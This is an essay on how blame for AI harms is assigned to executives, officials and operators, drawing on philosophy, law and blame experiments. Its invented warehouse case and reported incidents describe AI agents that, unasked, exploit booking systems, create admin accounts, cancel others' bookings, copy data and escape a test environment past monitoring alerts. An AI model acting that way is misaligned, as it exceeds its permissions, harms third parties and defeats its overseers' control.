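# Blaming executives and officials for AI harms, and what it does to governance

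## What it means to blame a person for an AI harm

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone, loses their money or damages their property, many people have usually contributed. Engineers trained the system, managers released it, a business used it and officials allowed it. Yet public anger, lawsuits and some laws target one visible person, often the chief executive of the company that built the system, sometimes a town councillor who voted for a data center. Philosophers and lawyers debated when such blame is fair long before AI, mostly in cases involving governments and large companies, and most of their distinctions apply to AI too.

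### The warehouse case

A furniture wholesaler uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software on its own. An employee asks it to book twenty unloading slots for Thursday at another company's warehouse, but Thursday is full. Although nobody told it to break into any system, the agent finds a flaw in the warehouse company's booking system, creates an administrator account for itself, cancels twenty bookings that belong to other firms and takes the slots. It also copies a customer list. The warehouse company needs two weeks to work out what happened.

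This case is invented, but similar ones have been reported. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a man in Australia who left it to his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking software and took another customer's place for him. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the company's technical report. An internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission about two months before the breach. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. OpenAI said that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier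 response".

In the warehouse case, the developer is the company that built the agent, and the deployer is the wholesaler that put it to use. The parties controlled and knew very different things.

| Contributor | What they controlled | What they knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's researchers | The training, including which behavior it rewarded | Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting past a blocked tool |
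| Developer's safety staff | Tests and advice, with no power to stop a release | An agent had broken into a connected system in a test six weeks before release |
| Developer's chief executive | The release date, the safety budget, who reports to whom | Left open, because the verdict turns on it |
| Developer's board | The choice of chief executive and the company's risk policy | A one-page summary of risks each quarter |
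| Investors | Money and its terms | A late release would cost market share |
| Wholesaler (deployer) | The agent's permissions; its managers had switched off the step at which a person approves each action | The developer's general warning that agents can act unexpectedly |
| Employee (user) | One sentence of instruction | Nothing relevant |
| Regulator | A power to demand test results, which it had not used | Agents from other companies had escaped tests |

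The warehouse company had also left a hole in its own system.

### Five ideas inside one word

A person contributes causally to a harm if it would not have happened without something the person did or failed to do. This is a low bar, and both the employee's one sentence and the investors' money meet it. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) lowers it a little further for cases in which somebody else would have done the same. He still counts an act if it would have been necessary had there been no other sufficient cause. Otherwise, each contributor could be excused on the grounds that someone else would have done it.

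Moral responsibility for a harm requires more than causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the two usual conditions, control and knowledge. The person must have acted freely enough, and must have been aware of what they were doing and its possible consequences. The employee meets neither condition for the break-in.

Blame is a response to a person for a wrong, and it ranges from a private judgement to a public demand that they resign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets aside the looser sense in which a hurricane is to blame for a wrecked harbor. Philosophers still dispute whether blame is essentially a judgement, an emotion, a changed attitude or a protest. It matters for public life that people can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them, and can blame someone they know does not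 deserve it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that those who caused the harm by a faulty act deserve the blame.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Bovens calls the judging party a forum, which could be a court, a board or a legislative committee. Cooper and colleagues point out that people can be accountable because of their rank or their ability to pay, without being directly responsible for the harm.

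Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (Lima and Cha, 2020) describes how, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian, most of the blame fell on the safety operator inside, while Uber took on the duty to remedy the consequences. The operator may be an example of what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human who takes the blame for a machine they barely controlled.

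Liability, accountability and blame are also separate in the warehouse case. A strict liability rule could make the developer pay damages even if its staff had taken every reasonable precaution. Its chief executive might owe a legislature an explanation without owing anyone damages. A manager who suppressed the safety team's warning might deserve considerable blame but never be taken to court.

Personalization of blame means treating a harm with many causes as the doing of one identifiable person. Thompson, again borrowing from Feinberg, distinguishes calling someone "a cause", which reports a fact, from calling them "the cause", which takes a further judgement, often about what people in their position ought to do. Outsiders tend to make that judgement by rank, blaming leaders because the harm happened "on their watch", as *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*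 (2026) puts it. Fortune illustrated Kahn and Forlini's (2026) story, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The picture didn't accuse him, but it gave readers his face to associate with the incident, rather than the faces of the on-call staff who had let the test continue.

Scapegoating means giving a person more blame than their control, knowledge and duties justify, which relieves others of blame they deserve. It differs from personalizing a story, because a personalized story may well name somebody who deserves a large share of the blame, while a scapegoat may be an engineer who has never appeared in the news.

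### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of finding who is responsible when many people contribute to an outcome. He was writing about government, and he rejected both of the usual solutions. Blaming only the person at the top may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm. Thompson adds in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that a leader who ceremonially "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and that the search for the people actually responsible often stops there. Holding only the organization responsible condemns or excuses all its members alike.

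Thompson's own answer is to look harder for individuals and to describe the harm more narrowly. Everyone in the table helped cause the warehouse break-in, but it is possible to name who switched off the approval step, or who let training go on rewarding agents for getting past blocked tools. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) likewise think it too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing in principle. Naming nobody is not a safe default either. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 deliberately avoided assigning individual blame, and Thompson thinks its recommendations suffered because readers could not tell which offices needed redesign.

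Thompson grants that the harm can exceed the sum of everyone's faults, even when a thorough search has found them all. A careless permission setting is a small fault and a hurried release is perhaps a middling one, yet together they let an agent into a stranger's computers. I suspect people are tempted to blame one person because assigning the remainder to that person makes the total blame match the harm.

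### The responsibility gap

A learning machine may do something for which no person is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) bases this argument on control. Under an ordinary machine's operating manual, the operator is responsible for whatever the machine does within its specification, and the manufacturer for whatever it does outside. A machine that changes its own rules in use upsets this division. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, badly damaging a business deal. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will settle at an optimum overall, but still could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, so society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with a responsibility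 gap.

Even if an AI agent stops learning after its release, its maker may not fully control what it does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists what shapes an agent's behavior: the developer's or deployer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, its tools, other agents and its surroundings. No user, developer or deployer controls all of these.

The main reply is that someone can be liable for a harm even when nobody is to blame for it. Matthias says in a footnote that he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, and much of the alarm depends on doing so. Blame requires control and knowledge, but liability requires only a rule about who pays. Legislators long ago wrote such rules for companies without settling whether a company is a moral agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) offers corporate law, which assigns liability to the firm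 as a single legal entity, as a model for harms by groups of AI agents. Matthias himself allows that when an accident is nobody's fault, society can spread the cost through taxes and insurance.

Current law may leave no one liable for some harms caused by AI agents. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find in an agent acting alone. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that an agent might do something for which a person would face prosecution, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful, so victims would have to prove negligence. A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would make developers pay even when they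 took reasonable care.

The gap in blame is also narrower than it looks. Somebody decided to release the agent, even though nobody intended the break-in, and Matthias concedes in passing that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warning of its dangers. The Hugging Face agent went "far beyond what researchers intended", according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. But staff had seen milder versions of the behavior weeks earlier, which gave them some control over whether a worse one followed.

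Other, more ordinary features of AI harms also make attribution hard. Some harms are statistical. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer that its makers tuned to hardly ever miss a tumor, which also meant more false alarms. They could estimate how many healthy people would get a frightening result, but not which ones. Harms can also surface late, because an agent works out of its maker's sight, and by then the people who made the decisions may have moved on. Harms can also be spread across many victims. Each firm that lost a slot at the warehouse lost one delivery, which is hardly worth legal action.

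These puzzles about blame are real, but they can also serve as excuses. Cooper and colleagues, including Helen Nissenbaum, repeat her 1996 warning that developers dismiss faults as inevitable "bugs" and that people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Opacity is also a weaker excuse than it sounds. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone, without examining the software.

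### Control, knowledge and duty

How much blame a person deserves depends on three things: how much control they had over what went wrong, what they knew or should have known, and their duty to prevent it. Philosophers supply the first two conditions. Duty is also needed because most failings of executives are omissions, and people with no duty to act also failed to prevent the harm. In Thompson's example, an oil company executive contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig, but the executive's failure can still rank among the most important causes if it was a dereliction of duty. Psychologists have reached a similar view. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) uses a model from Malle and colleagues in which blame for an unintended outcome depends on whether a person was obliged to prevent it and able to do so.

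Nobody can put numbers on a person's knowledge, control and duty, but considering all three is enough to decide the easy cases. The safety staff knew a great deal, controlled little and did their duty by writing a warning, so they deserve no blame. Whether the chief executive deserves blame is harder to decide and depends on what happened to that warning.

Suppose the chief executive read the memo, which described the test in which an agent broke into a connected system and asked for a delay until the researchers had fixed the problem, and still released the agent on schedule. Control, knowledge and duty are all present, so blame is apt. Philosophers disagree about whether a person must foresee the exact kind of harm or only harm in general, but the memo described a break-in, so the executive is to blame on either view. Pleading that investors left no choice does not help much. Thompson treats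 "I had no choice" as a claim about which options were realistically open, and the executive could have released the agent with the approval step locked on. Overruling a warning does not by itself prove fault, because a safety team may object to every release and weighing its objections is part of the executive's job. The chief executive, even if reckless, did not switch off the wholesaler's approval step, so the blame for that stays with the wholesaler's managers.

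Suppose instead that a middle manager withheld the memo, so the chief executive had the power to act but didn't know there was a reason to. Thompson holds that ignorance excuses an executive unless it is deliberate or negligent. On this view, an executive can be negligent without having foreseen the particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when people have strong incentives to finish fast. A chief executive who paid bonuses for early releases and gave the safety team no way around its managers deserves blame for that arrangement, but one who had built a sound reporting channel that the manager then blocked deserves little. Some philosophers would excuse more. On the strict view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are culpable for their ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act or omission that they knew at the time was wrong. Critics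 answer that people could then escape blame by never thinking about whether they were doing wrong, and the critics seem right about anyone who runs a company.

The last possibility is that the chief executive suspected a problem and arranged not to find out. Alex Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) opens with the head of a car company who suspects that managers are faking emissions tests, turns down an investigation and orders advisers never to raise the matter again. Sarch's basic definition of willful ignorance is seriously suspecting that something is true and deliberately failing to take reasonable steps to find out, so forgetting to ask does not count. US courts may treat a willfully ignorant person as if they had known, on the theory that deliberately avoiding the truth is as bad as knowing it.

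*Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (Deborah Hellman, 2009) criticizes that theory, arguing that people who contrive their own ignorance are only sometimes as culpable as those who know. It discusses a defense lawyer who suspects a client of perjury. Sarch also wants limits on the doctrine. A lawyer's role may supply a reason not to inquire, but it is hard to think of one for a chief executive whose product may be breaking into other people's computers. Ignorance does not excuse this executive, who had a duty to find out and used their control to avoid doing so. From outside, they look just like an executive whom nobody told, because both can truthfully say they did not know, and the only difference may be one email telling the safety team to stop sending memos to the executive.

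## Why people look for a person to blame

Outsiders almost never see the email that would show whether an executive avoided the truth or never heard it. They judge anyway, often on the day the news breaks, from a few facts about what went wrong and who was in charge. Psychologists have studied such judgements for decades, and some now run the same kinds of experiment with an AI system as one of the possible causes of the harm. The results show that people tend to look for a human who did something wrong. They don't always want to punish the boss, and whom they blame depends heavily on whom the story mentions.

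### How one contributor becomes the cause

When several people contribute to a problem, breaking a rule can be enough to make one of them seem like the cause. Avery's *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, a law article on accidents that involve both people and machines, describes a small experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser that shows this. In the scenario, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One Monday an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Although each had taken one pen, participants on average said that Professor Smith, who had broken the rule, caused the problem and that the assistant did not.

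*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reviews other such habits. People usually give more weight to events close to the harm than to remote ones. They also give more weight to free and deliberate human acts than to natural events, and more to acts whose results someone intended or could foresee. But closeness matters much less when the person near the harm behaved properly and someone further back in the chain of events broke a norm.

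A chief executive is typically many steps removed from the harm, which should offer some protection from blame. That protection probably ends once someone reports that the executive ignored a warning or cut a safety budget.

### The chairman who did not care

*Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003) reports the best-known experiment on blaming a business leader. Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits and affect the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants only profit, and the program goes ahead. It harms the environment in one story and helps it in the other.

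Of the people who read the story about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the story about help, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. In both stories, he foresees the side effect and is indifferent to it.

Knobe repeated the test on 42 people to check that the result wasn't specific to corporations, this time using a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77% of participants called that effect intentional, but when it took them out of danger, 70% said the effect was not intentional. Across the two experiments, participants gave the leader an average of 4.8 points of blame out of 6 for the bad side effect and only 1.4 points of praise for the good one. A later review, *The Knobe Effect*, lists replications with other stories and in different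 cultures and age groups. Researchers still disagree about the explanation, including whether the result reveals anything about the ordinary concept of intention.

For executives, the experiment shows something fairly narrow, which is that people will describe a leader's indifference as intention when the result is bad. This matters because the public and the law both tend to treat deliberate harm as worse than careless harm. Blaming the chairman is still reasonable, since he controlled the decision and knew for certain what would follow.

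Knobe asked only about the chairman, though, and not about the vice-president who brought him the plan or the employees who carried it out. The experiment therefore can't show that people prefer to blame the person at the top. It also can't show how people judge someone who accepted a risk, because the chairman was told the harm would happen. An AI executive usually hears only that a system might do damage, as in the memo about the warehouse agent.

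### A name or a face

People may also react more strongly to a wrongdoer they can identify. *The Devil You Know* (Small and Loewenstein, 2005) tested this with a game, described in Blanke and Twardawski's *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*. Players could share money with their group, which benefited everyone, or keep it for themselves. In a second round, those who had shared could spend some of their own money to punish those who had not. They punished identified players more harshly than unidentified ones, even though the identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. Self-reported anger accounted for the effect.

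Later experiments make it difficult to apply the finding that people want to punish identified offenders more directly to AI companies and their founders. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov expected the same result in 2009 but found that people wanted to punish identified offenders less. Daphna Lewinsohn-Zamir and colleagues found in 2017 that identification made people more lenient about minor offences such as littering and breach of contract. In a 2019 study of sexual harassment allegations, participants judged an identified offender more favorably than an unidentified one and gave less support to disciplinary action or criminal charges. This research was inspired by an older claim that people help an identified victim more than an anonymous one, but Blanke and Twardawski cite a 2024 reanalysis that found signs of publication bias and strong evidence against any average effect.

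Blanke and Twardawski think the punisher's role explains the conflicting results. In Small and Loewenstein's game, the punishers were victims who had lost money to the people they punished, while in the studies that found leniency, they were onlookers. A victim thinks mostly about the harm, so identifying the offender gives existing anger a target. An onlooker who learns about the offender may start to understand why the person did it. An experiment by Tehila Kogut fits this explanation. Identifying the offender made participants who took the victim's perspective want to punish more, and those who took the offender's perspective want to punish less. In a second experiment, which assigned no perspective, identification again made people more lenient.

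None of those studies had directly compared victims with onlookers, so Blanke and Twardawski designed an experiment to do it. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a service that reviews study plans, accepted theirs before any of the data existed. The plan gives reasons to expect the two groups to differ, but it is not evidence that they do.

Some newer evidence doesn't fit their explanation. *Of Facts and Faces* (Seubert, Micheli and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports four experiments with 436 people in all. Participants watched a game played for real money and could punish an offender or compensate a victim. They punished more when they could see the offender, but written information made no difference. This may be because seeing a face provokes people. If so, a founder's photograph above a news story could matter more than anything the story says about the founder's life.

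This evidence is limited when applied to executives. The games compare a known individual with an unknown one, never a person with a company. A famous founder also differs from an anonymous player because many people already have an opinion of the founder. It is also unclear who counts as an onlooker. Most readers of a story about a runaway AI agent have lost nothing to it, but some may believe that AI threatens their job or town and may react as victims do.

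### Credit, guilt and control

Identification affects how severely people punish a wrongdoer they have already found. Research on leadership may explain why they pick the leader in the first place. *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), by the management researchers James Meindl, Sanford Ehrlich and Janet Dukerich, argued that people overestimate how far leaders determine a company's results, especially when those results are very good or very bad.

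Leaders try to achieve company results, so crediting them for those results is consistent with Knobe's finding that the chairman gets almost no praise for helping the environment, which was a side effect the chairman didn't care about. An AI founder could therefore get full credit for a successful product, full blame for the damage it does and very little credit for any incidental good. Founders who encourage the idea that they built the company alone have little reason to complain when people hold them responsible for its failures.

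Overestimating a leader's influence is an honest mistake, but scapegoating can have less innocent motives. Zachary Rothschild and colleagues proposed in 2012 that people scapegoat to reduce guilt about their own part in a harm, or to regain a sense of control when a harm has no clear explanation. When they tested this with environmental damage, participants blamed a scapegoat more after reading either that people like themselves had caused the damage or that its causes were unknown.

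Neither motive depends on what the scapegoat did, and AI incidents give people many occasions for both. The wholesaler's managers who switched off the approval step have reason to feel guilty, and they would feel better if the developer's chief executive were entirely to blame. People who had no part in the break-in may find it unsettling that a program broke into a stranger's computers for reasons its makers can't fully explain. The chief executive's greed is a much more comfortable explanation. These are extrapolations, since Rothschild and colleagues were not studying AI.

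### When a machine is among the suspects

Carro and Lagnado studied how people assign blame when an AI system does the damage. In their basic story, a man asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. Participants in Britain and the United States rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less.

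In the first experiment, 50 people gave the AI an average of 78 points of blame and the user 45. When they explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

The second experiment varied how much the AI decided for itself, with just over 50 people reading each version. When Brown explicitly ordered the hack, participants gave him 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When he made only the vague request, they gave him 50 and the AI 74. In the most extreme version, he asked for nothing and only told the AI about his political ambitions, and the AI concluded that it should gather money to gain influence. Participants still gave him 49 points, almost the same as when he had asked for money.

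Brown seems to have done nothing to deserve this blame. Participants' ratings in that version varied widely, and some may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were unsure. But the result at least suggests that people still blame a human when that human contributed almost nothing.

The third experiment, with 160 people, reversed the roles. An AI told Brown to make money quickly, and Brown decided to hack the bank. Brown received 94 points for this decision, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the decision. The AI received 26 points for its vague instruction, compared with 50 for Brown when he had given the instruction. Carro and Lagnado compare this with earlier work by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, in which people blamed a robot less than they blamed a human or a corporation for the same decision.

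The fourth experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the developer had not tested the AI's security adequately. In the other, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. The table shows the average blame ratings alongside those from the second experiment, which did not mention a developer.

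| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User makes a vague request, no developer mentioned | 50 | 74 | – |
| User makes a vague request, developer tested too little | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User orders the hack, no developer mentioned | 87 | 47 | – |
| User orders the hack, developer knew of the danger | 88 | 49 | 78 |

People blamed the developer more than anyone else when the user's request was innocent, and nearly as much as the criminal when it was not. These results count against the fear that the public would excuse the makers of an autonomous machine.

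Carro and Lagnado also conclude that mentioning the developer lowers people's ratings of the user but not of the AI. Their data don't establish that the effect is specific to the user. After the vague request, blame for the user fell by 13 points and blame for the AI by 5. Only the user's drop was statistically significant, but the two drops did not differ significantly from each other. When the user ordered the hack, mentioning the developer did not lower his blame at all.

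The stories also differed in other ways. In the version without a developer, Brown wanted the money for a political campaign. The version with a developer left this out and added that Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised, which if anything should have made him look worse.

A fifth experiment, also with 160 people, described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. It added no humans to the scenario. When the user's request was vague, blame for the user dropped to 28, lower than when the developer appeared. Perhaps any additional contributor, human or not, reduces the user's share of the blame. If so, a news story that mentions only the chief executive would concentrate blame on that person, although Carro and Lagnado did not test this.

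Participants blamed the developer about equally for releasing a system it knew to be dangerous (78 points) and for failing to test properly (82), even though they rated the developer that knew of the danger as much better able to foresee the hack (81 points against 62). They seem to have regarded failing to check for danger as about as bad as knowingly ignoring it. This is not a clean test, because the story about the developer that knew also included a criminal who could absorb some of the blame. Both developers had also done something wrong, unlike the executive whose manager hid the memo, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a leader who had set up proper tests but never received the results.

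### Unfairness, bad luck and who had control

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with a total of 1,153 people in the United States. Participants separately rated, from 0 to 6, how much blame the AI system, its developer and its user (the firm or hospital that deployed it) deserved.

In the first experiment, 209 people read about a technology firm whose AI rejected a job applicant named Taylor. The AI gave no reason, said that she lacked experience, or said that it had rejected her because she was a woman. The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the firm, but not for the AI. Saying that she lacked experience did not change how much people blamed any of the three, which suggests that explainable systems may not by themselves help people find the responsible human.

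The second experiment, with 406 people, was set in a hospital. Taylor arrives at the emergency room with symptoms of a heart attack, but the hospital's AI classifies her as non-critical and she waits eight hours. In one version a doctor then examines her and prescribes medication, and in the other she dies of a heart attack before receiving proper care. Her death increased blame for everyone, most of all for the hospital. A third experiment, with 538 people, repeated this with other patients and illnesses. Across the three experiments, unfair reasons had their largest effect on blame for the developer, and harm had its largest effect on blame for the organization using the system.

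Lima and colleagues suggest that people blamed whoever controlled what went wrong. A developer can decide how a system reaches and explains its decisions, while a hospital can decide whether to use it on patients. This plausibly accounts for how people assigned blame for the sexist explanation, but it fits the patient's death less well. In both versions, the hospital adopted the same AI and left the same woman waiting eight hours, so its control was the same and only the outcome differed.

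Two chief executives might release equally dangerous AI agents, one of which breaks into a warehouse while the other never finds a flaw it can exploit. The public will be furious with the first executive and won't have heard of the second. Philosophers call this moral luck, and some of them defend blaming people more when their carelessness happens to do damage, but it is a problem for anyone who wants blame to improve safety.

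Participants disagreed sharply about whether it makes sense to blame software. When asked to explain their ratings, some who gave the AI almost no blame said things like "blame cannot be assigned to software". Others stressed that the machine had made the decision, and they blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans. They also blamed developers slightly more than other participants did, by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale.

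In their third experiment, Lima and colleagues told some participants that the system had learned which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer. Matthias thinks a responsibility gap opens under roughly this condition. The information was meant to change how much control participants thought the developer had over the decision, but it barely did. Many people may assume that whoever builds a machine controls it, and a sentence about machine learning doesn't change their minds. They are often right that the builder had the most control, but they will overestimate that control when a system does something its makers could not have predicted.

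### Blaming the person who takes over

The experiments described so far might suggest that people blame those who built the system, but Avery's experiments suggest that they can blame the driver instead. Avery's experiments test Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, which rests on case studies such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Avery finds the idea compelling but calls the evidence for it anecdotal.

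Avery asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to read about sixteen crashes of a partly self-driving car. Before each crash, the AI told the human driver to take over. The crashes varied in how much practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0, "definitely the human driver", to 100, "definitely the AI". The average was 12.5, and it was below 28 for every crash. When Avery replaced the AI on the scale with its developers, another 30 people again gave an average of about 12.5. When the company was the alternative, 30 more people gave an average of 15.4. A further 35 people answered questions about blame, legal liability and proximate cause (a cause close enough to the harm to make someone liable), and they also put all three on the driver.

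Blaming the driver is sometimes reasonable. In several of the stories, the driver had been steering for half an hour or more before the crash, and it is not clear why the AI should be blamed. But people also blamed drivers who had only moments to react. Research on automation finds that humans perform badly when they suddenly have to take over from a machine, because their attention has wandered, their skills have decayed and they have come to trust the machine too much.

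A second experiment tested whether relying on a machine's advice affects blame differently from relying on a person's. Avery told 130 people about a judge who set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when about $5,000 would have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent significant time in jail before the case collapsed, and researchers later suspected racial bias. Half the participants read that an AI had recommended the amount, and half that a human expert had. They assigned fault on a scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser). The average was 46.8 with a human adviser, close to an even split, and 37.6 with an AI adviser. Participants therefore put more of the fault on the judge when the advice came from an AI, even though the judge had the same duty to review the case in both stories.

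Avery calls this "fumble bias" and explains it by moral capacity. Participants rated the AI much lower than either human on its capacity for moral judgement, and the parties with lower ratings tended to receive less fault. The scale may also explain the result, because it made participants divide fault between the judge and the AI and left out the people who had built the AI. Someone who thought that the makers could be at fault but the software could not would have had to put more of the fault on the judge. In the driving experiments, Avery included the developers and the company as options, which hardly reduced the driver's share of the fault, but nobody has shown that the same would be true of the judge.

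The bias also seems fairly easy to correct. In a follow-up with 80 people, half read a summary of the research on why handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. They averaged 49.4, while the rest averaged 38.3. The summary stated clearly that handoffs set people up for failure, so some participants may have just followed its cue. But jurors would get the same cue from an expert witness who said this.

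Avery's participants blamed the driver far more than the company, while Carro and Lagnado's blamed the developer far more than an innocent user. Earlier research is just as divided, and Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the systems more than the humans. The difference between the first two studies probably has a lot to do with their stories, since participants in both mostly blamed whoever the story showed doing something wrong. In Avery's story, the AI had proven itself in testing and on the road, and the human was driving when the car crashed. In Carro and Lagnado's, the developer had skipped the tests, and the user had gone shopping.

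If that is right, the first facts to emerge about a real incident may determine who gets blamed. After the fatal Uber crash, the public could watch a video of the safety driver looking down just before the impact, but there was no comparable footage of people at Uber deciding how to test the cars.

### From the developer to the chief executive

None of these AI experiments asked participants to judge a chief executive. The developer is unnamed in Carro and Lagnado's study and could be a person or a firm in Lima and colleagues' study. Avery's study offers "the developers" and "the company" as options, but nobody who runs the company. Knobe's story does feature a business leader, a chairman, but it involves no AI and nobody else to blame. The claim that people's ordinary habits of judgement lead them to blame AI executives is therefore an inference that combines several different findings.

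It is reasonable to infer that people will blame executives for AI harms, because people blame developers heavily, blame humans more than machines for the same act, and tend to think that leaders control what companies do. But someone who is angry with "OpenAI" or "the developer" may be content to blame the company and feel no need to look for an individual inside it. People might also be just as likely to blame an engineer, who was closer to the work.

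Nobody yet knows how much of the anger at AI executives comes from what they did and how much comes from their being the most visible people to blame. An experiment could settle much of this question at modest cost. Participants would all read the same story about a harmful AI system and rate the company, its engineers and its chief executive separately. Some would read that the chief executive had seen a warning, others that a manager had hidden it, and half of each group would see a photograph.

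### Motives that follow the facts

Some motives for blame depend on the same things that make a person responsible. People ask whether someone broke a rule, meant to do harm or could have foreseen it, and these questions correspond fairly closely to duty, control and knowledge. But people also blame because they feel guilty about their own part in a harm, want a simple explanation or feel angry at a person they can identify, and these motives would lead them to blame an innocent executive just as readily.

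The preference for blaming humans over machines is harder to classify. It makes sense not to blame software, which can't feel guilty or reform, but less sense to shift its share of the blame to the nearest person. Participants in Avery's bail experiment seem to have shifted it to the judge, and the same could happen to an executive at the other end of the chain of responsibility.

One way to tell the motives apart is to see whether the blame changes when a fact changes. Suppose that people furious with the developer's chief executive learn that a manager had hidden the memo and that the company's reporting rules were sound. Those who cared about responsibility should shift some of their anger from the executive to the manager, while those who needed a culprit will probably find a new reason to blame the executive.

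This test examines the accuser's motives, so it can't show whether the accused is at fault. Someone who blames an executive out of guilt may still be right.

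## How organizations and governments move blame

People often decide whom to blame for a failure based on the first facts to come out, and the organization involved usually has those facts before anyone else. It can use them to move blame down to the operator nearest the machine, or sideways to the machine or another organization. Blame can also move up to a leader, whom the organization then removes. Some of this is not deliberate. A company lawyer, a police chief giving an early interview and a headline writer short of space may all push blame onto the same person without speaking to each other.

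### Down to the operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for its failures, which protects the technology's reputation. The term reverses the role of a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash so that the people inside don't take the full force. Elish regards this as more than ordinary scapegoating because it comes from how such systems divide the work, with the machine having most of the control while the human keeps the formal responsibility.

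Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident "primarily on human error". But no instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in the reactor, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

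The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually. Two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. One of them pulled the nose up, but recovering from the stall required pushing it down. The stall warning made things worse because it stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, then sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but this plane still had the old ones.

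The autopilot had worked by regulators' standard. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as functioning correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though people are bad at sudden takeovers. If the handoff goes wrong, it is officially the pilot's failure.

Both sets of operators made serious mistakes, so the early accounts were one-sided but not false. Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer and the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are probably most at risk of being blamed when the story breaks before anyone has examined the machine.

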